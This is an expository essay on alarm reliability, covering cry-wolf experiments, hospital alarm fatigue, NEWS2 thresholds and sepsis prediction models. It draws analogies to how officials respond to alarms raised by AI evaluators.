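An alarm system also affects people when it is silent. The engineer Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is relaxing when it doesn't. For AI, a government complies when it acts on an evaluator's alarm, and relies when it treats a release as ordinary because no alarm sounded. In Meyer's account, false alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses mainly reliance. That would be rational, because a false alarm gives people reason to doubt later alarms, while a miss gives them reason to doubt later silence.

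*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports an experiment with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were wrong in 32 of 80 trials. The errors were all false alarms in one of those two groups and all misses in the other.

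| Alarm | Accuracy in detecting failures (*d′*) | Average time to report a failure | Time to report when a true alarm sounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | no alarm |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students responded as fast as those with a perfect alarm, so misses did not reduce compliance. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone system responded slowly to true alarms. They also steered worse than the perfect-alarm group when the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge, and they detected failures less accurately than students who had no alarm.

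The result is hard to interpret because the false-alarm-prone system sounded in 72 of 80 trials, so students seldom had a quiet trial in which to relax. Dixon and colleagues suggest that frequent interruptions, rather than distrust, could have disrupted the steering, and that students might have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm. The groups also had only about eight students each.

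Some of the same researchers had earlier recorded where participants looked while flying simulated drones with alerts that were 60% reliable (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*). According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew participants' eyes to the raw data and away from their other tasks, but the experiment was too small to settle the question.

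Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. In their first experiment, all the students in the three groups with the least reliable alarms took no action when the light was green, even though between half and nine tenths of their alarms were false. But these students had no raw data, so they could not show distrust of a green light by checking it. In later experiments that allowed checking, students checked green lights more often as those lights became less trustworthy, even though the alarms were becoming more trustworthy. Misses clearly reduce reliance on green lights, but whether false alarms also do so is still disputed. This matters to policymakers because, if they do, false alarms would make reassuring results less credible too.

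### Checking the raw data

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 80 students a way to check each alarm. A check took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer, but students could not order supplies while checking. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were real, no student ignored nearly all of them, and 98% of decisions about alarms were correct.

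Students made worse decisions when their alarms were more reliable, because they trusted more of them without checking. When 70% of alarms were real, only 82% of decisions were correct. Students were much more willing to accept a 10% risk of acting needlessly than a 10% risk of missing a fault, even though both errors carried the same penalty. Checking took time, and students in the three groups with less reliable alarms completed about 19% fewer orders than their counterparts in the first experiment.

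Two further experiments, with 60 students each, tested how robust the remedy was. Making a check take 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly. Adding a third task had a larger effect. When 10% of alarms were real, students ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored over 90%. When 30% were real, checking was still the most common response. Access to evidence therefore helps most when people have time to use it. Publishing test transcripts alongside an AI evaluator's alarm may not prevent a cry-wolf effect in a ministry where nobody has time to read them.

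These checks were also unrealistically good, because real reviewers can look straight at a rare danger and miss it. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners search bags for weapons. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect.

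Wolfe and colleagues later found that rarity mainly makes people's criterion for reporting a target stricter, without making them worse at telling targets from other objects. Short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a better criterion when targets became rare again. Evaluators could try something similar by giving reviewers batches of test transcripts that include known dangerous behaviour. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of the misses were hasty button presses, because volunteers often corrected their mistakes when they could change their last answer. Wolfe's group still found the effect in a range of harder searches, so haste probably explains only part of it.

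### Graded alarms and fixed rules

A graded or "likelihood" alarm has several levels, so that people can tell a weak signal from a strong one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested these alarms in 1988 with people who did a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers. The alarms helped them divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily demanding more of it.

In 2014, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared three alarm designs in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, testing 44 master's students on the chemical plant simulation. All three systems were equally accurate and gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. They differed only in how they divided those alerts into levels.

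| Design | Alert | Share that were real | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students with graded systems answered every red alert and took fewer needless actions than students with a single level of alert. But the number of misses did not fall significantly, because grading mostly moved the misses into the yellow level. In the two-level system, about 15 of the 52 yellow alerts were real, and students answered fewer than a quarter of the yellow alerts, so they probably missed 11 or 12 real faults. The same calculation gives about 13 for the single-level system.

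Students made the fewest wrong decisions overall with the three-level system, but Wiczorek and colleagues point out that they may have treated yellow as green. If so, a single alarm with a stricter criterion might have worked as well. Alert thresholds in AI safety plans carry a similar risk, because people may come to treat crossing one as a sign that nothing serious has happened yet.

Telling people how reliable an alarm is does not guarantee that they will respond consistently either. Manzey and colleagues gave students the exact numbers of hits, misses and false alarms after practice, and many still answered some alarms and ignored others, even though they had no way to tell them apart. Because every student received the numbers, the experiment cannot show whether the numbers helped.

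Manzey and colleagues recommend binding instructions to respond to every alarm when nobody can check it and a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Airlines commonly require this of pilots when a collision-avoidance alarm sounds. An AI developer could likewise commit in advance to pausing a release after every alarm until a second test is complete. The experiments give little indication of whether a company would keep to such a rule, because the students in them decided alone and within seconds, whereas a developer's managers would have weeks to argue for an exception.

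## Hospital studies of alarm fatigue

Hospital staff work with unreliable alarms for years, and a mistake can kill a patient, so their behaviour is a stricter test of the cry-wolf effect than a half-hour experiment with a small bonus. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a death in an American hospital that drew press attention in 2010 to alarm fatigue, a weaker response after many alarms that needed no action. The patient's monitor had given several low heart rate alarms before the heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

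### What sets off a bedside monitor

A bedside monitor measures a patient's vital signs through sensors, such as electrodes that pick up the heart's electrical activity. It raises an alarm when a vital sign stays above its upper limit or below its lower limit for a few seconds. It also checks for dangerous heart rhythms. For example, six or more abnormal beats in a row, at 100 a minute or faster, set off an alarm for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal if it continues.

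Some of these alarms are false. A patient brushing their teeth, for example, can shake the electrodes enough that the signal looks like a lethal rhythm. Others are true but need no action, such as an alarm for a burst of tachycardia that stops by itself after a few seconds. An actionable alarm is correct and gives staff a reason to act.

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units, with 77 beds, in March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms that had signaled one of six abnormal heart rhythms, and found that 88.8% were false.

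That percentage is more representative of the alarms than of the typical patient, because one person with a weak heart signal accounted for 45% of the sample. It also varied widely by type of alarm. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, were false, compared with 97% of those for an abnormally slow rhythm.

Even when an alarm was true, the patient seldom needed treatment. After excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each attack, Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. Only 12 of these attacks lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

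The monitors' most common alarm, for extra heartbeats, occurred 854,901 times in the month, though it had lost its original purpose. Doctors used to give drugs to suppress such beats, until a trial published in 1989 found more deaths among patients on the drugs than among those on a placebo. The hospital had silenced these alarms, but the software was still producing them 24 years after the trial was published.

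### Response times on video

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) tested whether alarms that need no action slow nurses' responses in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. They filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours, with up to six cameras per room. They measured response time from the start of an alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked in through a door or window. They counted only alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room.

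The researchers also classified 2,445 alarms about the children's condition:

| Type of alarm | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Technically false | 24.4% | 61.1% |
| True, no action needed | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Actionable | 12.9% | 1.0% |

The intensive care monitors seem fairly accurate at detecting abnormal vital signs, since three quarters of the alarms were true, but poor at detecting when staff need to act.

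Nurses responded more slowly when the same patient had recently had many non-actionable alarms. A statistical model gave these times:

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min |

In the raw data for the ward, the median response was 9.8 minutes in the lowest group and 8.3 minutes in the highest, so the typical response did not slow. But nurses took 58 minutes to answer three quarters of the alarms in the highest group, while they answered the same share within 18 minutes in the lowest. The delay came from a minority of alarms that went unanswered for a very long time.

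Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload. A very sick child could set off more alarms and also keep the nurse busier, which would produce the same pattern without any alarm fatigue.

Their larger study, published in 2017, did adjust for other factors, and the pattern disappeared. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time. The study covered 38 nurses and 100 children, whose monitors produced 11,745 alarms. Only 50 were actionable. Other circumstances mattered a great deal:

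| Circumstance | Median response | Median response otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min |
| The nurse had one patient (otherwise more than two) | 3.5 min | 10.6 min |
| The nurse had less than a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min |
| The child was under the complex care service | 5.3 min | 11.1 min |
| Earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min |
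| No family member was in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min |

Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, adds that nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average, and concludes that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. This may be too generous, because the 2015 study counted an alarm as actionable if staff intervened, and a nurse who arrives quickly is more likely to find a problem that still needs intervention. The reviewers also counted cases in which staff should have intervened but didn't, which reduces this bias but probably doesn't remove it.

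Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, looked for the cues nurses use when responding to alarms. They followed ten premature babies in private rooms at a Dutch hospital for about 2,400 hours, and the equipment produced 5,967 critical alarms in that time. A small camera photographed each doorway every five seconds. When an alarm sounded with no nurse in the room, one entered within 90 seconds 26% of the time.

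Three cues stood out: the type of alarm, how long it lasted, and the baby's illness. Compared with an alarm for low oxygen, the odds of a response were 47% higher for a slow heart rate and 65% lower for a ventilator problem. The odds rose by 15% for every extra 20 seconds that an alarm lasted. Nurses responded more to babies with acute illnesses, such as blood infections, than to babies with chronic lung disease, whose low-oxygen alarms rarely needed action. Differences between babies explained 30% of the variation. The nurses' accounts are consistent with the video. Only 23% said they went straight to the room after a critical alarm, and most said they first looked for more information on their handheld devices.

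American nurses gave similar reasons when researchers asked them to explain their decisions aloud. The editorial *Thinking Aloud* (2019) reports that nine nurses heard 45 alarms from outside a patient's room and went in for 15 of them. Only five of those visits were necessary. The nurses most often stayed out because they had just checked the patient, or because relatives or other staff were in the room. The editorial cautions that having to give reasons may replace the quick, intuitive judgement nurses normally use.

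### Attempts to cut the number of alarms

The simplest remedy is to change the default alarm limits. One intensive care unit did this, disabled some alarms and trained its nurses, and its alarm count fell 24%, from 64,500 to 49,319. These measures were not enough to improve alarm fatigue, according to the resulting paper, *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*.

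Briefly delaying alarms can remove more of them, because many end quickly. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Fernandes, Miles and Lucena (2020), in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, cite a review by Winters and colleagues in which delays cut false alarms by 25% to 67%.

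But a delay also takes time that a patient in real danger may not have. In the data from Drew and colleagues, waiting ten seconds would have removed 85% of the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia and kept all 12 life-threatening ones. Waiting 30 seconds would have removed more, but all 12 attacks that lasted that long were cardiac arrests, so they reject that delay. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence linking episodes of low oxygen that last over a minute in very premature babies with later death and disability. A 30-second delay would use up half of that minute before anyone heard an alarm.

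Duplicate alarms are safer to cut. One patient in the intensive care study had a known, persistent irregular heartbeat, and the monitor sounded an alarm for it 15,296 times. The same patient's heart rate hovered just above the default limit of 130, which produced another 15,433 alarms. Drew and colleagues suggest sounding an alarm for an irregular heartbeat only when it starts or stops, and raising the heart rate limit for a patient like this to 150.

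*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) tested alarm limits tailored to the patient. In a simulated ward, 15 nurses and assistants faced 18 alarms under default settings, and another 15 faced 11 under tailored ones. The default group answered 68.9% of alarms and handled 9.5% wrongly, while the tailored group answered 86.7% and handled 2.6% wrongly.

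Most of the rise in the share of alarms answered could have occurred without any change in behavior. Both groups had the same eight actionable alarms, and the tailored settings removed only non-actionable ones. Someone who answered all eight actionable alarms and half of the others would answer 72% of alarms under the default settings and 86% under the tailored ones. The fall in errors is better evidence of a real improvement, although the participants treated mannequins.

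Tailoring also depends on equipment that nurses can operate. Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, gave 30 intensive care nurses 40 routine tasks on a monitor their hospital already used. Half failed to set a particular lower limit for blood pressure, and half could not sort out false heart rhythm alarms.

These results mostly concern the number of alarms, which is much easier to measure than harm to patients. Drew and colleagues mention an estimate that lengthening a delay from 5 to 15 seconds would cut alarms by 70%, but it came from old recordings and could not show what would have happened to the patients. They were running a randomised trial of a 20-second delay with a lower oxygen limit to find out. Without such evidence, a hospital that halves its alarms cannot tell whether it has made patients safer.

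### Desensitised or discounting?

The term "alarm fatigue" suggests that nurses hear so many alarms that they become desensitised and stop noticing or reacting to any of them. A rival explanation is that they still notice the alarms but have learned that most mean nothing, so they rationally discount the uninformative ones. In signal detection theory, desensitisation would make nurses worse at telling real emergencies from false alarms, while discounting would make them demand more evidence before they act.

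The two explanations make different predictions:

| Change | If nurses are desensitised | If nurses are discounting |
|---|---|---|
| More alarms, same share real | Slower responses | Little change |
| Same number of alarms, larger share real | Little change | Faster responses |
| More false alarms of one type | Slower responses to every type | Slower responses to that type |

The 2015 study counted earlier alarms from the same patient, so it cannot show whether nurses responded slowly because noise had worn them down or because they had learned that this child's monitor was unreliable and discounted its alarms. The 2017 results favour discounting, because nurses responded quickly to lethal rhythms and to children who had needed help before, and the number of recent non-actionable alarms made no difference. New nurses' faster responses fit either explanation, since experienced nurses have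 both heard more alarms and learned more about which ones to ignore. Nurses also slowed down with each hour of a shift, which looks more like ordinary tiredness.

A Swedish study comes closer to testing the third prediction. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed severe alarms in 11 seconds and milder ones in 132 seconds. By their estimates, an extra 100 alarms an hour would add about 0.8 seconds (7%) for severe alarms and 21 seconds (16%) for milder ones, so staff mostly kept responding quickly to severe alarms. Some of the difference may come from the equipment, because milder alarms stopped by themselves if the patient recovered, while staff had to silence severe ones by hand. Johansson and colleagues also could not tell which alarms were true.

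Surveys add little evidence. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) found no significant difference in fatigue scores between German nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, but only 70 nurses took part. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue. On balance, discounting explains the video evidence better, but an experiment that separately varied the number of alarms and the share that are real would be far more convincing.

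Discounting alarms isn't necessarily safe. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, so under the earlier rule a nurse who knows nothing else about an alarm should answer it if a miss is more than 234 times as bad as a wasted visit. A missed cardiac arrest surely is. But those monitors produced about 21 alarms an hour for each child, so a nurse with three such patients would hear more than one a minute, and answering them all would leave no time for anything else. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) likewise points out that simultaneous alarms force nurses to choose between patients. Nurses therefore have to judge which alarms to leave unanswered.

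Distrust can also lead staff to disable alarms, which then cannot warn them of a real emergency. In *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms*, Sowan, Tarriela and colleagues (2015) surveyed 39 intensive care nurses, and 38 agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead staff to switch alarms off inappropriately.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Suppose a ward has 100 alarms a day, five of them real, and removes half of all alarms at random. The ward would then miss two or three real events a day. Desensitised nurses should respond faster because they hear less noise, but nurses who discount alarms because most are false should respond as before, since the share of real alarms is still 5%. Removing 50 false alarms instead would double that share to 10% and should help in either case. If nurses are discounting, showing them the evidence behind each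 alarm would also help, while telling them to be more vigilant would mainly produce more wasted visits.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

An intensive care nurse may hear more alarms in a day than an AI evaluator sees in a year. The number of evaluators' alarms is therefore unlikely to desensitise officials, although the much larger number of public warnings about AI might. The more relevant risk is that officials will discount evaluators' alarms because they don't trust them to be right, and a few apparent mistakes could be enough to damage that trust.

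Nurses also have a great advantage in learning which alarms to discount, because they can walk to the bed and usually find out within minutes whether the patient is in trouble. After the AI Security Institute's December result, people could agree on the score and still disagree about whether the models could break into a defended company. An official who never learns whether past alarms were right has no sound basis for discounting the next one, and may rely instead on the reputation of whoever raised it. The Philadelphia nurses' skill is therefore a poor guide to how well officials would choose which alarms to discount.

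Some of the engineering lessons apply better to AI evaluation. Evaluators can count repeated alarms from one faulty test as a single problem, as a hospital should with repeated alarms from one patient's weak heart signal. They can rerun a test before announcing a surprising result, as long as the developer holds back the model in the meantime so that the delay doesn't use up the time needed to respond. They should also retire an alarm when the action it was meant to prompt no longer makes sense.

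Someone also has to be assigned to respond to alarms. The Swedish emergency departments had no staff assigned to their central monitors, and nearly everyone Johansson and colleagues interviewed thought the whole team shared responsibility for alarms. One physician said that an alarm could keep beeping while the nurse was away because colleagues assumed it was someone else's problem. An AI alarm sent to several agencies at once could go unanswered for the same reason, even if they all believed it.

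## Trials of scores that detect deteriorating patients

A patient can be slightly abnormal in several ways without setting off any of a bedside monitor's alarms. An early warning score adds these small abnormalities together, and the total determines who must come to the patient and how soon. Researchers have tested how well such scores predict emergencies and, less often, whether patients do better when staff use them, which may not happen even if the score predicts well.

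### Adding up small signs

By 2012 many British hospitals had their own early warning score. The scores covered different vital signs and weighted them differently, so staff who moved between hospitals or wards could misread a patient's total. That year the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, introduced a single National Early Warning Score (NEWS) to replace them. The current version, NEWS2, dates from 2017.

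The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) explains that its committee had to choose between alerts for one extreme sign, alerts for a high total and a mixture of the two. The committee set the points partly from data and partly by clinical judgement. Some of its members then tested the score on 198,755 sets of vital signs from 35,585 hospital stays, and compared it with 33 other scores. NEWS was best at identifying patients who would die, have a cardiac arrest or unexpectedly need intensive care within 24 hours. It also needed the fewest alerts for each such event.

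At first, the College treated one extreme sign as seriously as a total score of 5. A later analysis found that responding to single extreme signs as well as to total scores of 5 or more would increase the workload by 40% and detect only 3% more bad outcomes. The College therefore recommended a weaker response to single extreme signs in NEWS2.

The score covers six vital signs, plus whether the patient needs extra oxygen. These are the points in the official chart, the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017):

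| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more |
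| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused or not fully alert |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

Consider a patient with these readings:

| Reading | Points |
|---|---|
| 22 breaths per minute | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation of 95% | 1 |
| No extra oxygen | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure of 105 | 1 |
| Pulse of 112 | 2 |
| Alert | 0 |
| Temperature of 38.4 °C | 1 |
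| **Total** | **7** |

No single reading scores 3, so an alarm that waited for one extreme sign would have stayed silent. The total of 7 requires an emergency response, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017):

| Score | Next measurements | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least every 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | At least every 4 to 6 hours | A nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to call for more help |
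| 3 for any one sign | At least hourly | The patient's medical team reviews the case |
| 5–6 | At least hourly | A clinician trained in acute illness assesses the patient urgently |
| 7 or more | Continuous | A team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment |

Because the score uses fixed bands, a small change in one measurement can change the required response. If the patient's pulse were 110 instead of 112, the total would be 6 and the critical care team would not have to come. The College therefore tells staff to seek an urgent review whenever they are worried about a patient, whatever the score.

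The same scoring doesn't suit every patient. Some people with chronic lung disease have a target oxygen saturation of 88% to 92%, and too much oxygen can harm them. The original NEWS gave them up to 3 points for a saturation within that range, which raised concern that staff would give more oxygen than was safe. NEWS2 has a separate oxygen scale for these patients. The Royal College of Physicians advises against using the score for children under 16 or during pregnancy, because their bodies can respond differently to acute illness.

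### Choosing a cut-off

*Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022) measured how many emergencies each cut-off for an urgent response would catch, and how much work it would create, across 100,362 consecutive admissions to a large hospital in Birmingham, England. An emergency was a death or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours of a score.

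The Birmingham hospital was recording NEWS2 but still used an older score to call for help. This made the study more informative, because an alert looks false in the records if staff respond to it and prevent a cardiac arrest. NEWS2 alerts were not yet changing what happened to patients, although alerts from the older score still could.

The results for the two main cut-offs were:

| | Cut-off of 5 | Cut-off of 7 |
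|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 46.2% | 26.4% |
| Specificity | 94.8% | 98.6% |
| Patients assessed per event | 52 | 25 |
| Daily alerts per 100 patients, first score of each day only | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Daily alerts per 100 patients, at most one per patient | 12.3 | 4.1 |
| Daily alerts per 100 patients, every score | 37.6 | 12.9 |
| Full-time clinicians per 100 beds to answer every alert | 7.8 | 2.7 |

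The first three rows use each patient's first score of the day. The last row assumes that a response takes an hour.

The averages understate the extra work that the lower cut-off requires. Moving from 7 to 5 would have added 9,969 alerts and caught 115 more events, or 87 extra assessments for each extra event. By the earlier criterion formula, the lower cut-off is worthwhile only if missing an event is at least 86 times as bad as an unnecessary assessment. Adding an alert for any single sign that scores 3 would have caught only 20 more events for another 8,040 alerts, or about 400 assessments for each extra event.

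Even the lower cut-off missed more than half of the events, so the hospital still needed ward rounds and nurses who noticed trouble for themselves. Responding to alerts takes staff time away from those checks. Pankhurst and colleagues did not support applying the standard cut-off of 5 to every patient in their hospital, and concluded that doing so could make care worse overall.

Their figures also help to explain why adding up points works. Each extra point strengthened the evidence by a fairly similar proportion, raising the likelihood ratio by roughly 30% to 70%. The ratio was 1.3 for a first daily score of at least 1, 8.8 for at least 5 and 40 for at least 10. But events followed only 0.22% of first daily scores, so even with a cut-off of 5, only 1.9% of alerts were followed by an event.

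Earlier studies made early warning scores look more accurate, partly because of which scores they counted. Nurses measure a patient more often once they know the patient is ill. Nurses in Birmingham recorded an average of nine scores in the 24 hours before an event, compared with 4.5 on a typical day. When Pankhurst and colleagues counted every score, the area under the ROC curve was 0.85. When they counted only the first score of each day, which is closer to screening patients not yet suspected of deteriorating, it fell to 0.78.

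How useful a score appears also depends on which deaths a study counts. Of 1,076 deaths outside intensive care, 943 were of patients whose doctors had already decided not to attempt resuscitation. Pankhurst and colleagues left these patients out. A study that includes them credits the score with predicting many deaths that an emergency team would probably not have prevented.

### Do patients do better?

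The largest early test was MERIT, a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigned whole hospitals rather than individual patients. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) compared 12 Australian hospitals that introduced an emergency team with 11 that carried on as before. Staff at the 12 hospitals learned a list of criteria for calling the team and carried it on their identity badges.

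| Per 1,000 admissions | With the new team | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| Cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned moves to intensive care, combined | 5.31 | 5.86 |

Calls nearly tripled, but the difference in bad outcomes was well within what chance could produce (*p* = 0.64). One reason may be that staff often didn't call. Among patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. If a team reaches 30% of patients in danger and prevents 30% of the bad outcomes among them, the total falls by 9%. That is about the size of the difference in MERIT and far smaller than the 30% reduction the trial was designed to detect. The 30% figure may somewhat understate how often staff called, though, because it leaves out patients who recovered on the ward after the team came.

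Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET)*, think the most likely explanation for MERIT's weak results is that the trial was too small. Bad outcomes were rarer than expected and varied more between hospitals, so the investigators estimated that they would have needed over 100 hospitals. Chrysochoou and Gunn also call it "self-evident" that treating patients earlier is better, and say that colleagues at their own hospital agree that such teams save lives. MERIT's weak results are a good reason to want stronger evidence than these opinions.

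The investigators later looked for hospitals that had benefited. Chen, Flabouris and colleagues (2009), in *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, found that among hospitals with the new team, those that started with one more bad outcome per 1,000 admissions saw their rate fall by a further 0.59 during the trial. The team may help most where care is worst, or these hospitals may have had an unusually bad baseline period, which lasted only two months, and would have tended to improve anyway. For cardiac arrests, the hospitals without a new team showed the same pattern.

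MERIT also shows how before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell during the trial in the two groups combined, and the new team can't explain an improvement in hospitals that didn't have one. Yet most of the evidence that NEWS saves lives comes from before-and-after comparisons. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, found 20 studies, of which 17 compared a hospital with its own past and only one was a randomised trial. Pooling 11 studies, they estimated that using the score reduced the odds of dying in hospital by 21% (95% confidence interval 6% to 34%), but they rated the certainty of this evidence as low.

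### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can also buy computer models that calculate a patient's risk automatically. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of health record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their hospital's patients. They measured an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and only 12% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributes the disagreement to how sepsis was defined. Epic had used billing codes, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition.

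The workload depended on how soon sepsis had to follow an alert for the alert to count as correct. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that staff who reassessed patients each time the score passed 6 would assess 109 for each one who developed sepsis within four hours. Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, which would produce more false alarms. It also pointed to a smaller study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% fall in deaths from sepsis. The objection about the cut-off is fair for the number of false alarms, but not for the area under the ROC curve, which is calculated across all cut-offs.

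Epic released a second version in 2022, and hospitals can adjust it using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. It beat the first version everywhere. They then looked up the cut-off that each system would need to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

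| Health system | Cut-off needed | Area under ROC curve | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

A hospital in Michigan that copied Atlanta's cut-off would miss far more than 40% of its cases, and one in Atlanta that copied Michigan's would get many more false alarms. The 60% figure also overstates the share of cases the model catches. The model isn't reliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before it could make a usable prediction. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If we count them as misses, the model caught about 42%.

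Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saves lives. They suggest silencing repeat alerts about the same patient for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but, as they point out, doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

### Nurses as a filter and as a signal

Gabriel Escobar and colleagues published more encouraging results in 2020 from hospitals run by Kaiser Permanente, an American health care company. Their model combined vital signs with laboratory results and patients' other illnesses. Specially trained nurses working remotely reviewed each alert first, so that ward staff would not have to deal with all of them. According to Pankhurst and colleagues, the system produced only 2.8 alerts a day per 100 patients, and fewer of the patients at risk died within 30 days. In Birmingham, NEWS2 with a cut-off of 5 would have produced 12.3 alerts a day per 100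 patients, even with a limit of one per patient per day.

The hospitals introduced the model, the remote nurses and a planned response together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The nurses probably matter a good deal, because the chemical plant experiments showed that people respond to unreliable alarms much better when someone has time to check them.

Ward nurses also filter alerts in some British hospitals. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* explains that hospitals may let senior nurses decide not to act on a high score, for instance when the patient already has a treatment plan, or call for help when a patient with a low score worries them. Filtering alerts saves doctors' time, but it may expose the nurses to the cry-wolf effect instead.

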